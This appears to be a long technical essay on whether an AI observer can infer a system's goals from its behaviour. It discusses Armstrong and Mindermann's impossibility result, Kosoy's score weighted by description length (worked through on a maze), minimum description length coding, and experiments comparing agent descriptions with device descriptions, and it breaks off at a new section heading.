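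Several commenters thought the contrived law "E happens" was not a problem for physics, because physicists mainly want to predict events and this law predicts them perfectly. Kokotajlo replied that scientists also ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether anyone would have launched a missile if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Under the contrived law, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would have been harmless. One reader suggested that a good predictor could answer this without separate laws, by taking a record of everything so far, followed by a video of the codes going online, and predicting what comes next. This handles many such questions, but the predictor may also infer things from the video about how the codes leaked.

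A more convincing difference is the amount of data available. As another commenter observed, a law of physics maps each state of the world to the next, so a single history contains a vast number of examples of the law acting on different inputs. "E happens" fails as a law of this kind because it ignores the state it is given. A planner, by contrast, maps a goal to a policy, and a person provides only one example of this, with the goal hidden. To identify the planner, an observer would have to see which policies it returns for other goals.

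Experiments by Rohin Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah described training a neural network to act as the planner while also learning the goals from the behaviour of simulated people in small grid worlds, who had biases such as overvaluing immediate rewards. When the network was trained only to match their behaviour, the learned goals were close to arbitrary, and acting on them earned about zero reward on average, as acting on a random goal would.

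Two additions helped. In one version, the researchers supplied the true goals for half the tasks, so the network could learn the biases from those tasks and use them to infer the remaining goals. In the other, they first trained the network to plan optimally and then let it adjust to the observed behaviour, which kept it from drifting all the way to a reversed planner. Both versions assume the planner is the same in every task, and Shah conceded that this assumption relies on simplicity, since one planner could contain a separate rule for each task. Neural networks tend towards simple functions, so the failure without these additions fits Armstrong's view. It does not test Kokotajlo's hypothesis, because training a network is very different from searching for the shortest program.

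### Opposite goals with identical predictions

Kokotajlo thinks the result about reversed goals, Proposition 8, also proves too much. If simplicity can't separate a planner and goal from their reversed versions, then in any field it should fail to separate a theory from a version with some parts inverted so that the changes cancel out. Since Occam's razor is useful in other fields, he concludes the result must be wrong. Armstrong starts from the same premise but concludes that inferring preferences is unlike those other fields.

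Armstrong has the stronger argument here. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Physicists reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, but in practice they need Occam's razor only to choose between theories that fit the data so far and may make different predictions later. A goal and its reverse always predict the same behaviour, so physicists could ignore a choice of this kind, but someone trying to help a person still has to make it.

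A commenter on that post gives a less extreme case. Someone drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, they would rather not drink coffee but drink it because of some limitation or mistake. On another, they want heroin, as their behaviour after trying it would suggest, and have made the mistake of not trying it. With suitable assumptions about the person's irrationality, both accounts predict the same behaviour. A machine acting on the first would help them drink less coffee, and one acting on the second would bring them heroin.

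Kokotajlo's point about added twists doesn't help here either. The angels are an addition to Einstein's theory because describing what they do requires his equations. But a decomposition and its reverse are each the reverse of the other, so neither is the plain version to which the other adds a twist.

A reader called Veedrac raised a different objection, which Armstrong took up in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. Veedrac argued that the proof is about mathematical functions and doesn't show that a physical person competently pursuing something good is no simpler than one doing everything wrong in pursuit of something bad. Veedrac compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can rise or fall as things get hotter, and the two kinds of scale are almost equally simple, but some things really are hotter than others.

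Armstrong answered that having certain preferences is an interpretation an observer adopts for a purpose, not a fact about a person. Dennett's intentional stance is used to predict a system, whereas Armstrong's "preference stance" is used to find out what would satisfy it. He suspects that people confuse the two because evolution gave them a single capacity, empathy, that does both jobs. Empathy also makes "Thor is angry" feel like a simple explanation of lightning, although it is much more complex than electromagnetism. A machine without empathy could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong holds that it "would not be wrong."

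That goes further than Proposition 8, which is about what an observer can learn from a policy. Veedrac was appealing to knowledge of which mental states are good and which are bad. If an observer could get that knowledge by studying minds directly, it might rule out the reversed goal. The proposition would still be true, since behaviour alone would still be insufficient.

### Whether people have a goal to find

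The commenter who made the counting argument could imagine that physics runs on simple laws, but would be astonished if people's behaviour were driven by maximising a reward in their heads. This bears on Conjecture 9, because if the brain has no separate planner and goal, the shortest program for a policy probably doesn't have them either, and someone has to add the division afterwards. Armstrong made the related point that a program for a policy has to produce only one output, so it need not go through a planner and a goal.

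Kokotajlo objected, fairly, that the paper contains no argument for this, though he expects something similar. He thinks better theories of the brain will probably describe many components, and people will then have to debate which of them a helpful machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. This seems a better reason to believe Conjecture 9 than any Armstrong and Mindermann give, but it depends on how brains work, which no theorem about description length can establish.

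One reader suggested that what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching TV", is evidence about the planner and the goal, and not only about the policy. Armstrong replied that such remarks are also behaviour, and that an observer needs some further assumption to decide whether they are true. The contrived decompositions already reproduce every such remark, including "I do have goals". Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer must add "normative assumptions", and Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which only a few of them are needed to identify human preferences.

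Kokotajlo also offers a case in which simplicity seems to work. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. An observer could explain this by real concern plus a list of biases, or by a wish to appear concerned. Both explanations fit the behaviour equally well, but the second is much simpler. Many people would therefore conclude that the person doesn't really care, and so use Occam's razor to infer a preference. But the observer compares only ordinary human motives, and never considers that the person might value that exact sequence of donations for its own sake, or value nothing at all.

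## Scoring a goal by how rarely random policies do as well

Behaviour alone can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's contrived goals, because for any goal, some planner would turn it into the observed policy. Kosoy's proposal uses no planners. An observer works out how well the system's policy does on a candidate goal, and what share of randomly chosen policies would do at least as well. If only one in a million would, the system may well be pursuing that goal, but if half would, its success is almost no evidence that it is.

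### Optimization power

The idea goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of "optimization power". Given a ranking of the possible outcomes and some way of counting them, the measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of outcomes that rank at least as high as the actual one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the outcome scores 2 bits. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth about 40. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because real achievements are often much rarer than that. Yudkowsky notes that a trillion random rearrangements of a book's letters would not be nearly enough to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

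The measure doesn't account for how much is at stake. If a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, putting it in the right position is worth one bit. The measure also doesn't account for effort. One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that it mostly reflects the size of the problem and leaves out how many attempts the optimizer made. Another pointed out that the highest point is harder to find in a landscape with many hills than in a landscape of the same size with only one, but finding it scores the same number of bits. Yudkowsky answered that the measure only adds up outcomes and doesn't describe how hard they are to find for a particular kind of search. That seems acceptable for inferring goals, since an observer who has only the policy doesn't know how much effort went into it.

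The more serious difficulty is that someone has to supply the ranking. Yudkowsky imagines flipping a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking sequence, and asks how anyone knows that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. A mind that did want it would have achieved 30 bits of optimization. Such a preference is the copying goal applied to a coin instead of an agent.

### From outcomes to policies

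Kosoy's score applies the same idea to policies. Yudkowsky had already suggested this step, remarking that a plan's expected utility can be improbably high compared with that of all possible plans. Given beliefs ζ and a baseline ξ, which is a probability distribution over policies, the score of a policy π on a goal U is

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[ E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π) ],

where π′ is a random policy from the baseline, and E(U | π) is the expected utility of following π, calculated with the beliefs ζ. The score is never negative, and it rises by one bit each time the share of policies that do at least as well halves.

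Comparing policies instead of outcomes removes luck from the score. If someone wants to win a lottery with ten million tickets, winning scores about 23 bits as an outcome. But buying the winning ticket was no better a plan than buying any other, so if half of all baseline policies buy a ticket, the winner's policy scores 1 bit.

The definition must count ties. If the observer counted only the policies that do strictly better than π, the share would be zero and the score infinite whenever π was optimal. Every policy is optimal for the constant goal, so that goal would fit any policy perfectly. With ties included, every policy does at least as well as π on the constant goal, so the score is 0.

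The score depends only on how a goal ranks policies, so doubling all rewards or adding 100 to the total doesn't change it. An observer can therefore use whichever version has the shortest description. Squaring the rewards can change the score, because it can change which of two gambles has the higher expected utility. Kosoy made this point after a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's mathematical research on agents, asked whether any increasing function of a utility would work equally well.

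### Subtracting the length of the goal

Ranking goals by score alone would favour the copying goal, because no other policy does exactly what π does. Kosoy therefore combines the score with a simplicity prior. According to *PreDCA*, a written summary of a talk by Kosoy, the probability that a system with policy π has the goal U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π) ].

At one point the summary describes the random policy as doing worse than π, but its formula, like the one above, uses the probability that it does at least as well. Dividing by that probability is the same as multiplying by 2^g, so the weight equals 2^(g − K(U)), and ranking goals by weight is the same as ranking them by their net score, g − K(U). A goal gains a bit each time the share of policies that do at least as well as π halves, and loses a bit for each bit of its description. The summary shows why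 the second term is needed with the example of a table, which does extremely well at the goal of being exactly that table. A goal that rewards this would have to describe the table completely.

The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior probability of the goal U. Bayes' rule would multiply this prior by the probability that a system with goal U follows the policy π, whereas the formula multiplies it by the inverse of the share of policies that do at least as well as π. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to this kind of substitution, comparing it to a common misuse of p-values. Suppose that every optimizer achieves at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

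The same reader saw that the problem disappears if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, and Kosoy's weighting amounts to roughly this assumption. When a goal separates policies finely, those scoring between 2 and 3 bits make up an eighth of the baseline, and those scoring between 14 and 15 bits make up 1/32,768 of it. Multiplying each policy's baseline probability by 2^g brings the total for either group to between a half and one. An observer who uses the weighting therefore still makes an assumption about planning, though a vague one. They reason much like a Bayesian who thinks that a system with a given goal could be anywhere from hopeless to perfect at achieving it, with every number of bits about equally likely.

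Subtracting exactly one bit of score for each bit of description also corrects for the number of goals an observer tries. Someone who tries a thousand goals on a random policy should expect to find one on which it beats 99.9 percent of the others, just by luck. For any single goal, a random baseline policy scores s or more with probability at most 2^(−s). To reach a net score of n on a goal of length K, it needs a score of at least K + n, which has probability at most 2^(−K−n). Over all possible goals, these probabilities add up to at most 2^(−n), because the weights 2^(−K) add up to no more than 1 in a language where no program is the beginning of another. So a random policy has at most one chance in 128 of reaching a net score of 7 on even one goal, however many the observer tries.

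### Kosoy's versions from 2023

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes the net score as one of three similar measures of how far a policy is that of an agent:

g′(π) = sup [ −log₂ Pr[ E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π) ] − K(U, M) ].

Here "sup" stands for the highest value that any choice of U and M can reach or approach. M is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The system's beliefs are Solomonoff's prior for M, so choosing M determines the beliefs. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M, so it counts the complexity of the beliefs as well as that of the goal. This penalizes contrived beliefs, such as the robot's belief that departing from its patternless table of doors will cut the power, because describing them takes as many bits as describing the table.

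Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the score with the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as π, and then subtracts K(U, M). The baseline for g′ is a simplicity prior over policies. If a 50-bit program produces a policy that does as well as π, that policy alone has a baseline probability of about 2^(−50), and the score can't be much above 50. So g′ never exceeds the preferred version by more than a constant, but whether the two always agree up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy prefers the length version because it gives some policies a measure about equal to their entire description length, and Kosoy doesn't know whether g′ does too.

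The preferred measure exceeds a policy's description length by at most a constant, so only a long program can produce a policy with a high value. Random processes might be an exception, because a short program that flips coins can produce a policy with a very long description. Kosoy conjectures that the average value of the policies from such a program is still no more than about the program's length. This fits the calculation for net scores above, where a random policy rarely reaches a high value.

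### A maze with twenty junctions

Imagine a maze in which the corridor forks 20 times in a row. At 15 of the forks, one branch leads on and the other is a dead end. At the other five, both branches lead on. A policy is a list of 20 lefts and rights, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. The baseline gives each policy the same probability. The observed policy π has no pattern and reaches the exit.

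The observer knows the maze, so beliefs don't matter here. The description lengths in this table are invented, like the values assigned to the six operations earlier.

| Goal | Length (bits) | Policies that do at least as well | Score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 8 | 32 | 15 | +7 |
| Constant goal | 2 | all | 0 | −2 |
| Copying goal | 24 | 1 | 20 | −4 |
| Reversed exit goal | 9 | all | 0 | −9 |
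| Reversed copying goal | 25 | all | 0 | −25 |

Reaching the exit requires the right turn at 15 junctions, and the other five turns don't matter, so 2⁵ = 32 policies succeed. That is one policy in 2¹⁵ = 32,768, so the score is 15. This goal has a short description because the exit is an obvious landmark. The description of the copying goal lists all 20 turns and needs four more bits for the instruction to reward exactly those turns. Each reversed goal takes one more bit than the original, for the minus sign.

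The exit goal has a weight of 2⁷ and the copying goal has a weight of 2⁻⁴, so the exit goal is 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as probable. It is 512 times as probable as the constant goal. If these five goals were the only candidates, the exit goal would have about 99.8 percent of the total weight.

This result depends on both halves of the net score. The constant goal would be 64 times as probable as the exit goal if only simplicity counted, and the copying goal would be 32 times as probable as the exit goal if only the score counted.

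Elaborate versions of the exit goal also lose. Suppose a goal rewards both reaching the exit and taking the same five free turns as π. Its score is 20, five bits higher than the plain exit goal's. But specifying the five turns takes five bits, and specifying that the goal rewards them takes a few more. If the goal's full description takes 16 bits, its net score is +4. Adding a detail raises the net score only if it raises the score by more bits than it takes to describe. This also rules out goals that combine parts of the exit and copying goals, the kind of mixture that defeated the requirement that planner and goal be equally complicated.

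More behaviour widens the exit goal's lead over the copying goal. In a similar maze with 40 junctions, 30 of which matter, the exit goal has a net score of 30 − 8 = +22. The copying goal must now list 40 turns and still scores 40 − 44 = −4. The exit goal's lead therefore grows from 11 bits to 26. By contrast, more behaviour didn't widen a simple goal's lead among Armstrong and Mindermann's decompositions.

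The maze also shows why the observed policy has to be deterministic. A system that tosses a coin at every junction reaches the exit with probability 1/32,768, which is also its expected utility on the exit goal. Only the 32 successful lists of turns do at least that well, so the coin-tosser, scored as a single randomised policy, would have 15 bits, the same as a system that knows the way. Tossing the coins first and scoring the resulting list avoids this, because the list almost always ends at a dead end and scores 0. Kosoy defines the measures for deterministic policies, and the conjecture about random processes also applies the measure after the coin flips.

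### What happens to each contrived goal

Armstrong and Mindermann paired the constant goal with the indifferent planner, which held all the information about the behaviour. Kosoy's weighting has no planner to hold that information. A goal gains weight only if π does better on it than some other policies do. All policies do equally well on the constant goal, so its net score is −2 for every policy in every maze.

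This makes the constant goal a useful threshold. Suppose the observed policy turns into the first dead end. The exit goal then scores 0, for a net score of −8. The goal of ending up in that dead end does little better, because half of all policies end up there too, so it scores only one bit. The constant goal has the highest net score, −2. It seems right to conclude that a system that walks into the first dead end and stays there has no particular goal.

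The copying goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann paired with the greedy planner, has the opposite problem. It has the highest possible score, but each bit of that score requires a bit of description, and the four extra bits of description bring the net result below zero. Kosoy gives a general form of this argument for the length version. The policy π does as well as itself, so the shortest program for a policy that does as well is at most K(π) bits long. The copying goal contains π, so its length is also about K(π). Subtracting the goal's length from the program's length therefore gives about zero or less.

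With a uniform baseline, the argument holds only for policies without a pattern. "Always turn left" might take 6 bits, which would give its copying goal a length of 10, a score of 20 and a net score of +10. If the exit happened to lie at the end of 20 left turns, the copying goal would beat the exit goal. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a coin that always lands heads. There is no need to suppose that the coin *wants* to land heads, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description. Kosoy avoids this problem by using a simplicity prior as the baseline, since simple policies are common in it and "always turn left" therefore gets a low score. The copying goal's 24-bit length also depends on the assumption that no short program can find the turns by searching the maze, and dropping that assumption creates another problem.

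The anti-greedy planner was paired with the reversed copying goal. On that goal π does worse than any other policy, so every policy does at least as well and the score is 0. The reversed exit goal also scores 0, because π fails it as completely as possible. Its net score is −9, and the exit goal is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as probable as its reverse.

### Why the reversed goal loses

That last ratio doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour can't separate a planner and a goal from their reversed versions. The ratio comes from the direction of the inequality in the definition of the score, which counts the policies that do at least as *well* as π. One could just as easily count the policies that do at least as *badly*. The reversed exit goal would then have a score of 15 and a net score of +6, and the exit goal would have a net score of 0 − 8 = −8. An observer who allowed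 for both systems that are good at getting what they want and systems that are equally good at avoiding it would compare +7 with +6. The exit goal would be only twice as probable, because of the one bit for the minus sign.

The weighting therefore excludes the reversed goal only by assuming that the system does better than chance at achieving its goal. Nothing in the policy supports this assumption. It concerns how the system plans, so it is the kind of additional assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must make.

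Kosoy's position is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, although *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents the two as opposed. It says Armstrong and Mindermann hold that attributing a utility function on the basis of behaviour alone is essentially impossible, and it argues the opposite. Kosoy's weighting uses only the policy as data, but it restricts what the planner can be, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's argument allows any planner.

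Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person is optimal apart from some noise. Kosoy's weighting adds a much weaker assumption and doesn't require anyone to specify how the system errs or how good it is. A person who forgets things and procrastinates still does far better at most of their goals than someone moving at random would. If the same is true of a system, the observer can reject the reversed goal without a model of the system's biases.

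The assumption can be false. Suppose the hallway robot seeks chargers but has the lamp's meaning backwards, so it goes right on green and left on red. An observer who calculates expected utility from the lamp's true meaning will find that the robot does as badly as possible at reaching chargers and as well as possible at avoiding them, so the weighting will strongly favour the wrong goal.

Letting the observer infer the beliefs too, as in g′, makes the correct explanation available but doesn't single it out. "Seeks chargers and reads the lamp backwards" and "avoids chargers and reads the lamp correctly" assign the same expected utility to every policy, so they always have the same score. Only their description lengths differ, probably by a few bits. In a footnote to the overview, Kosoy acknowledges the general problem that changing the utility function and the beliefs together can leave the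 decision problem unchanged, and suggests that an observer who has to infer both should try to recover only their product.

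## Inferring a goal as compressing a policy

Kosoy's weighting subtracts one bit of score for every bit of a goal's description. At this rate, a goal's net score is roughly the number of bits saved by using the goal as shorthand to compress a policy.

### Two-part codes

Someone drops an object from various heights, times each fall, and wants to send the table of results to a colleague in as few bits as possible. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) describes sending Newton's formula relating height to time, then the heights, and then the small differences between the measured times and the formula's predictions. The colleague can rebuild the table exactly, and the differences take fewer bits than the times would.

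This is a two-part code. The first part encodes a hypothesis H, here the formula, in L(H) bits, and the second encodes whatever H leaves open about the data D, in L(D | H) bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total, L(H) + L(D | H). According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), Jorma Rissanen introduced both the principle and its two-part code in 1978.

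The principle guards against overfitting. A straight line through scattered points takes little space to describe but leaves large errors to list. A curve with one coefficient per point leaves no errors, but its coefficients take about as much space as the points did. The combined description of curve and errors is usually shortest for a fairly simple curve with small errors.

If the hypothesis assigns the data a probability, the ideal code for the second part takes −log₂ P(D | H) bits, so data with a probability of 1/8 take 3 bits. If the hypothesis only narrows the data down to a set of equally likely possibilities, the second part is the data's position in a numbered list of that set, and its length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* uses codes of this kind.

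Sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data, because a code designed afterwards could compress any given sequence to one bit. Grünwald shows that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of compressing a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits.

### The saving from stating a goal

Suppose one observer wants to tell another which policy a system follows. Both know the environment, the beliefs ζ and the baseline ξ. Without mentioning a goal, the sender needs −log₂ ξ(π) bits to specify the policy π. The alternative is to go through a goal U:

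1. The sender states U, which takes K(U) bits.
2. The sender states the performance level v, the expected utility that π achieves on U. Call the cost of this L(v).
3. The receiver works out which policies achieve at least v. By the definition of the score g, these policies have a total baseline probability of 2^(−g). Within this set, π has probability ξ(π) / 2^(−g), so picking it out takes −log₂ ξ(π) − g bits.

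Subtracting the total from the cost of the direct message gives the saving:

−log₂ ξ(π) − [K(U) + L(v) − log₂ ξ(π) − g] = g − K(U) − L(v).

Apart from the cost of the performance level, this is the net score. The baseline probability of π itself cancels out.

In the maze with twenty junctions, a direct message lists all the turns and takes 20 bits. The table shows how many bits each of the maze goals would take instead, leaving out the performance level for now.

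| Goal | Bits to state the goal | Bits to pick out π | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 8 | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Reach the exit by the same free turns | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Constant goal | 2 | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Copying goal | 24 | 0 | 24 | −4 |
| Reversed exit goal | 9 | 20 | 29 | −9 |

The goal of reaching the exit narrows the options to 32 policies, and five more bits identify the right one. The constant goal rules out no policies, so the two bits that describe it are wasted. The copying goal moves all 20 turns from the second part of the message into the first and adds four bits of instructions.

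The exit goal has only two performance levels, success and failure, so sending the level takes one bit and the saving drops to 6. A goal that measures money to the last cent might need a long number. To avoid this, the sender can instead send the score rounded down to a whole number of bits, s. The receiver then considers every policy that scores at least s, and the total baseline probability of those policies is at most 2^(−s). Grünwald gives a simple code that takes 2 log₂ s + 1 bits for a positive whole number s. For a score of 15 that is almost 9 bits, more than the exit goal saved, but for a score of 1,000 it is only about 21 bits. The net score is therefore a good estimate of the saving when behaviour is long and complicated, and a poor one in a toy maze unless the goal has few levels.

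*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) borrows an everyday example of this kind of shorthand from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect the gap between simple goals and complicated policies to widen as machines become more capable.

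However, a policy can be compressible without having a goal. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, define the *randomness deficiency* of a string x under a probability distribution P as

d(x | P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | P),

where K(x | P) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given P. It measures how much shorter x's best description is than the description based on P. A string drawn from P has a deficiency above c with probability at most 2^(−c). The earlier limit on how often a random policy reaches a high net score follows the same pattern. Since naming a goal is one way of describing a policy, a large saving guarantees a large deficiency, up to a constant.

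A large deficiency does not show that a policy has a goal. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros. Similarly, a policy that turns at random for the first half of a long maze and always left for the second half would have a large deficiency, but we wouldn't need a goal to explain it. To tell whether a system has a goal, an observer should also check how well a description without goals explains its behaviour.

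### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes such a comparison. It defines a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal together with a rate of errors in pursuing it. Any system can be described either way, so the paper compares how economically each description accounts for the system's behaviour. Its example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network simply reacts to the position on the board, but describing it as a device means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights. The agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

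Let x be the inputs a system has received and y the outputs it has produced. Each device d assigns a probability to the outputs given the inputs, and so does each goal u once it has an error model, π_u. Orseau and colleagues average over all the devices and over all the goals, with prior weights w:

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x) and M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x).

They give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule yields

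P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)].

Since code lengths are negative logarithms of probabilities, the more probable explanation has the shorter code. A mixture's code is never much longer than a two-part code. If one goal has a weight of 1/4, the agent mixture's code is at most 2 bits longer than the code based on that goal alone, and it can be shorter if other goals also fit.

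For each goal, the error model works out the best actions from the system's current position. With probability 1 − ε the system picks one of them, and with probability ε it picks one of the others. Nobody knows ε, so the model averages over every value from 0 to 1. If T⁺ of the system's T actions were among the best available, the average is

∫ (1 − ε)^(T⁺) ε^(T − T⁺) dε = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

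where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. The code length is the negative logarithm of this, which has a simple reading. The factor T + 1 pays for stating how many steps were right, and C(T, T⁺) pays for stating which ones. Further factors pay for saying which action the system took whenever several were equally good or equally bad.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving up, down, left and right through a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter chose its moves. The agent mixture gave equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it: wall, empty, or one of the four colours. This makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, and so about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The device mixture learned a rule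 by counting. If the triangle had been in a situation n times and moved left k of those times, the mixture gave another left move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4).

The results below are negative log-likelihoods in nats (natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits). A lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, 19.5 |
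| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, 6.9 |
| Taking a poor route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, 11.5 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, 25.5 |
| Switching goals on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, 34.2 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, 2.5 |

A margin of 6.9 nats makes the straight path about 940 times as probable under the agent mixture. The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, so at least 15 steps must have led away from the balloon or into a wall. It is still stronger evidence of a goal than the straight path, with odds of almost 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and the many good moves outweigh the bad ones.

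For the circling triangle, the agent mixture did worse than guessing. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would use 34.7 nats over 25 steps, and the agent mixture used 37.5. The device mixture quickly learned the repeating rule.

Wall-following is less clear than its margin suggests. Orseau and colleagues grant that one might want to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", and answer that a simple reaction to a wall in front explains the path without any such wish. But avoiding walls was not one of their four goals. The experiment shows that turning at walls explains the path better than seeking a balloon does, and leaves open how the rule would compare with a goal about walls. (They also report a margin of 17.24 for this path, which doesn't match their own likelihoods, though the device wins easily either way.)

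In the fifth run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it, and goes to the green one instead. People often change their minds, so Orseau and colleagues added a mixture over all sequences of goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching at step t. Without this addition, the agent mixture scored 92.14 because half the path looked like a string of mistakes, and the device mixture won. With it, the agent mixture won by the largest margin of all. When no switches occur, allowing for them adds little to the score, at most the logarithm of t + 1 by step t.

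Comparing devices with agents can favor one explanation even when neither compresses the path. The comparison gives a 92 percent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but guessing would encode its path in only 138.6 nats, fewer than either mixture needs. Bayes' rule divides all the probability between devices and agents, so it can't reject both. A net score would be negative for all four goals here, which seems more informative.

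These experiments support the idea that a goal can describe behaviour more briefly than a rule of reaction, using a method that runs on a computer. They do not test whether simplicity excludes contrived goals, since all four goals were sensible and had equal weight. Orseau and colleagues also outline a general version that includes every computable device and reward function, weighted by length. In that version, the treatment of computing time becomes important.

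### Counting errors and counting better policies

An error-rate code and Kosoy's score can give different savings for the same behaviour. In the maze with 40 junctions, 30 of which matter, a policy that makes all 30 turns correctly takes 18 bits to describe through the exit goal under Kosoy's score: 8 for the goal and 10 for the free turns. That saves 22 bits. An error-rate code applied to those 30 turns needs about 5 more bits to record that there were no mistakes, which reduces the saving to about 17.

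Now suppose the policy makes one wrong turn, at the last junction that matters. The system ends up in a dead end, so every policy does at least as well as this one on the exit goal. The score falls to 0 and the net score to −8. The error-rate code needs only about 5 more bits to record the mistake and its position, so it still saves 12 bits. Someone who watched the system take 29 correct turns in a row would probably find the error-rate code's result more plausible.

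The score works better than an error-rate code when mistakes are frequent but harmless. An error-rate code adds length for every departure from the best action, whether it delays the system by a second or destroys it. A walker who zigzags across a field and arrives slightly late makes many mistakes, yet very few random policies would get there at all, and the score reflects this. A noise model in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones falls between the two. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its measure on such a model, the maximum causal entropy framework from inverse reinforcement learning, and gives algorithms for computing the measure.

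Error-rate codes also treat the reversed goal differently. Averaging over every ε from 0 to 1 includes values near 1, which describe a system that almost always picks a wrong action. Suppose that on each of ten mornings the hallway robot goes left on green and right on red. All ten choices are right if its goal is to reach the charger and wrong if its goal is to avoid it, but the code takes log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, in both cases. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed goals, only the lengths of the goals can separate them. Limiting ε to values below one half would favour the goal of reaching the charger, but only by assuming that the robot is right more often than wrong. The problem is milder in the gridworld, because a triangle that is always wrong can still choose among several wrong moves, and none of the four goals was the reverse of another.

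Finally, Kosoy's score requires the complete policy, including what the system would do in situations that never arise. The method of Orseau and colleagues requires only the actions the system took, which are usually all an observer has.

### Compressing the world instead of the policy

Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, also connects goals with code lengths, but there the state of the world is compressed. A code designed for a world that probably contains a house gives short descriptions to states with a house and long ones to states with piles of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house therefore shortens the description of the world in this code.

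The same construction works for any utility function u over a finite set of world states. Let M₂ be the model that gives a state X a probability proportional to e^(αu(X)), where α is any positive constant. The code length of X under M₂ is then a constant minus a multiple of u(X), so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing expected code length. With α = ln 2, each unit of utility is worth exactly one bit. If M₁ is the distribution of states that the agent's choices actually lead to, the expected code length splits into two terms:

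H(M₁) + D(M₁ ‖ M₂).

The entropy H(M₁) measures how unpredictable the world is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(M₁ ‖ M₂) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a world that follows M₁ using a code made for M₂. An agent therefore maximizes its utility by making the world more predictable and more like M₂.

Kokotajlo asked how this could work for a goal like maximizing paperclips, since utility may have no upper limit while a code length can't go below zero. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone has optimized it, so there are more bits to remove. If the number of paperclips has no limit, every state needs infinitely many bits, but the differences between states remain finite, and Wentworth compares only those differences.

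The equivalence holds for every utility function, including contrived ones. Under the copying goal, M₂ gives short codes to the histories that π produces and long codes to all others, and π minimizes the expected length. That length doesn't include the description of M₂ itself, so the equivalence can't help an observer choose between goals. It describes what it means to pursue a given goal, whereas Kosoy's weighting compares candidate goals.

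In a comment on Wentworth's post, localdeity objected that optimization need not compress the world much. Suppose a state takes 100 bits to describe, and someone dislikes a random quarter of all states and likes the rest equally. Moving the world into a state they like reduces the space of possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58. The word "compression" suggests a larger effect, but the arithmetic is right and agrees with Yudkowsky's measure, which gives 0.42 bits for achieving something that three quarters of all outcomes would satisfy.

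### Patterns without goals

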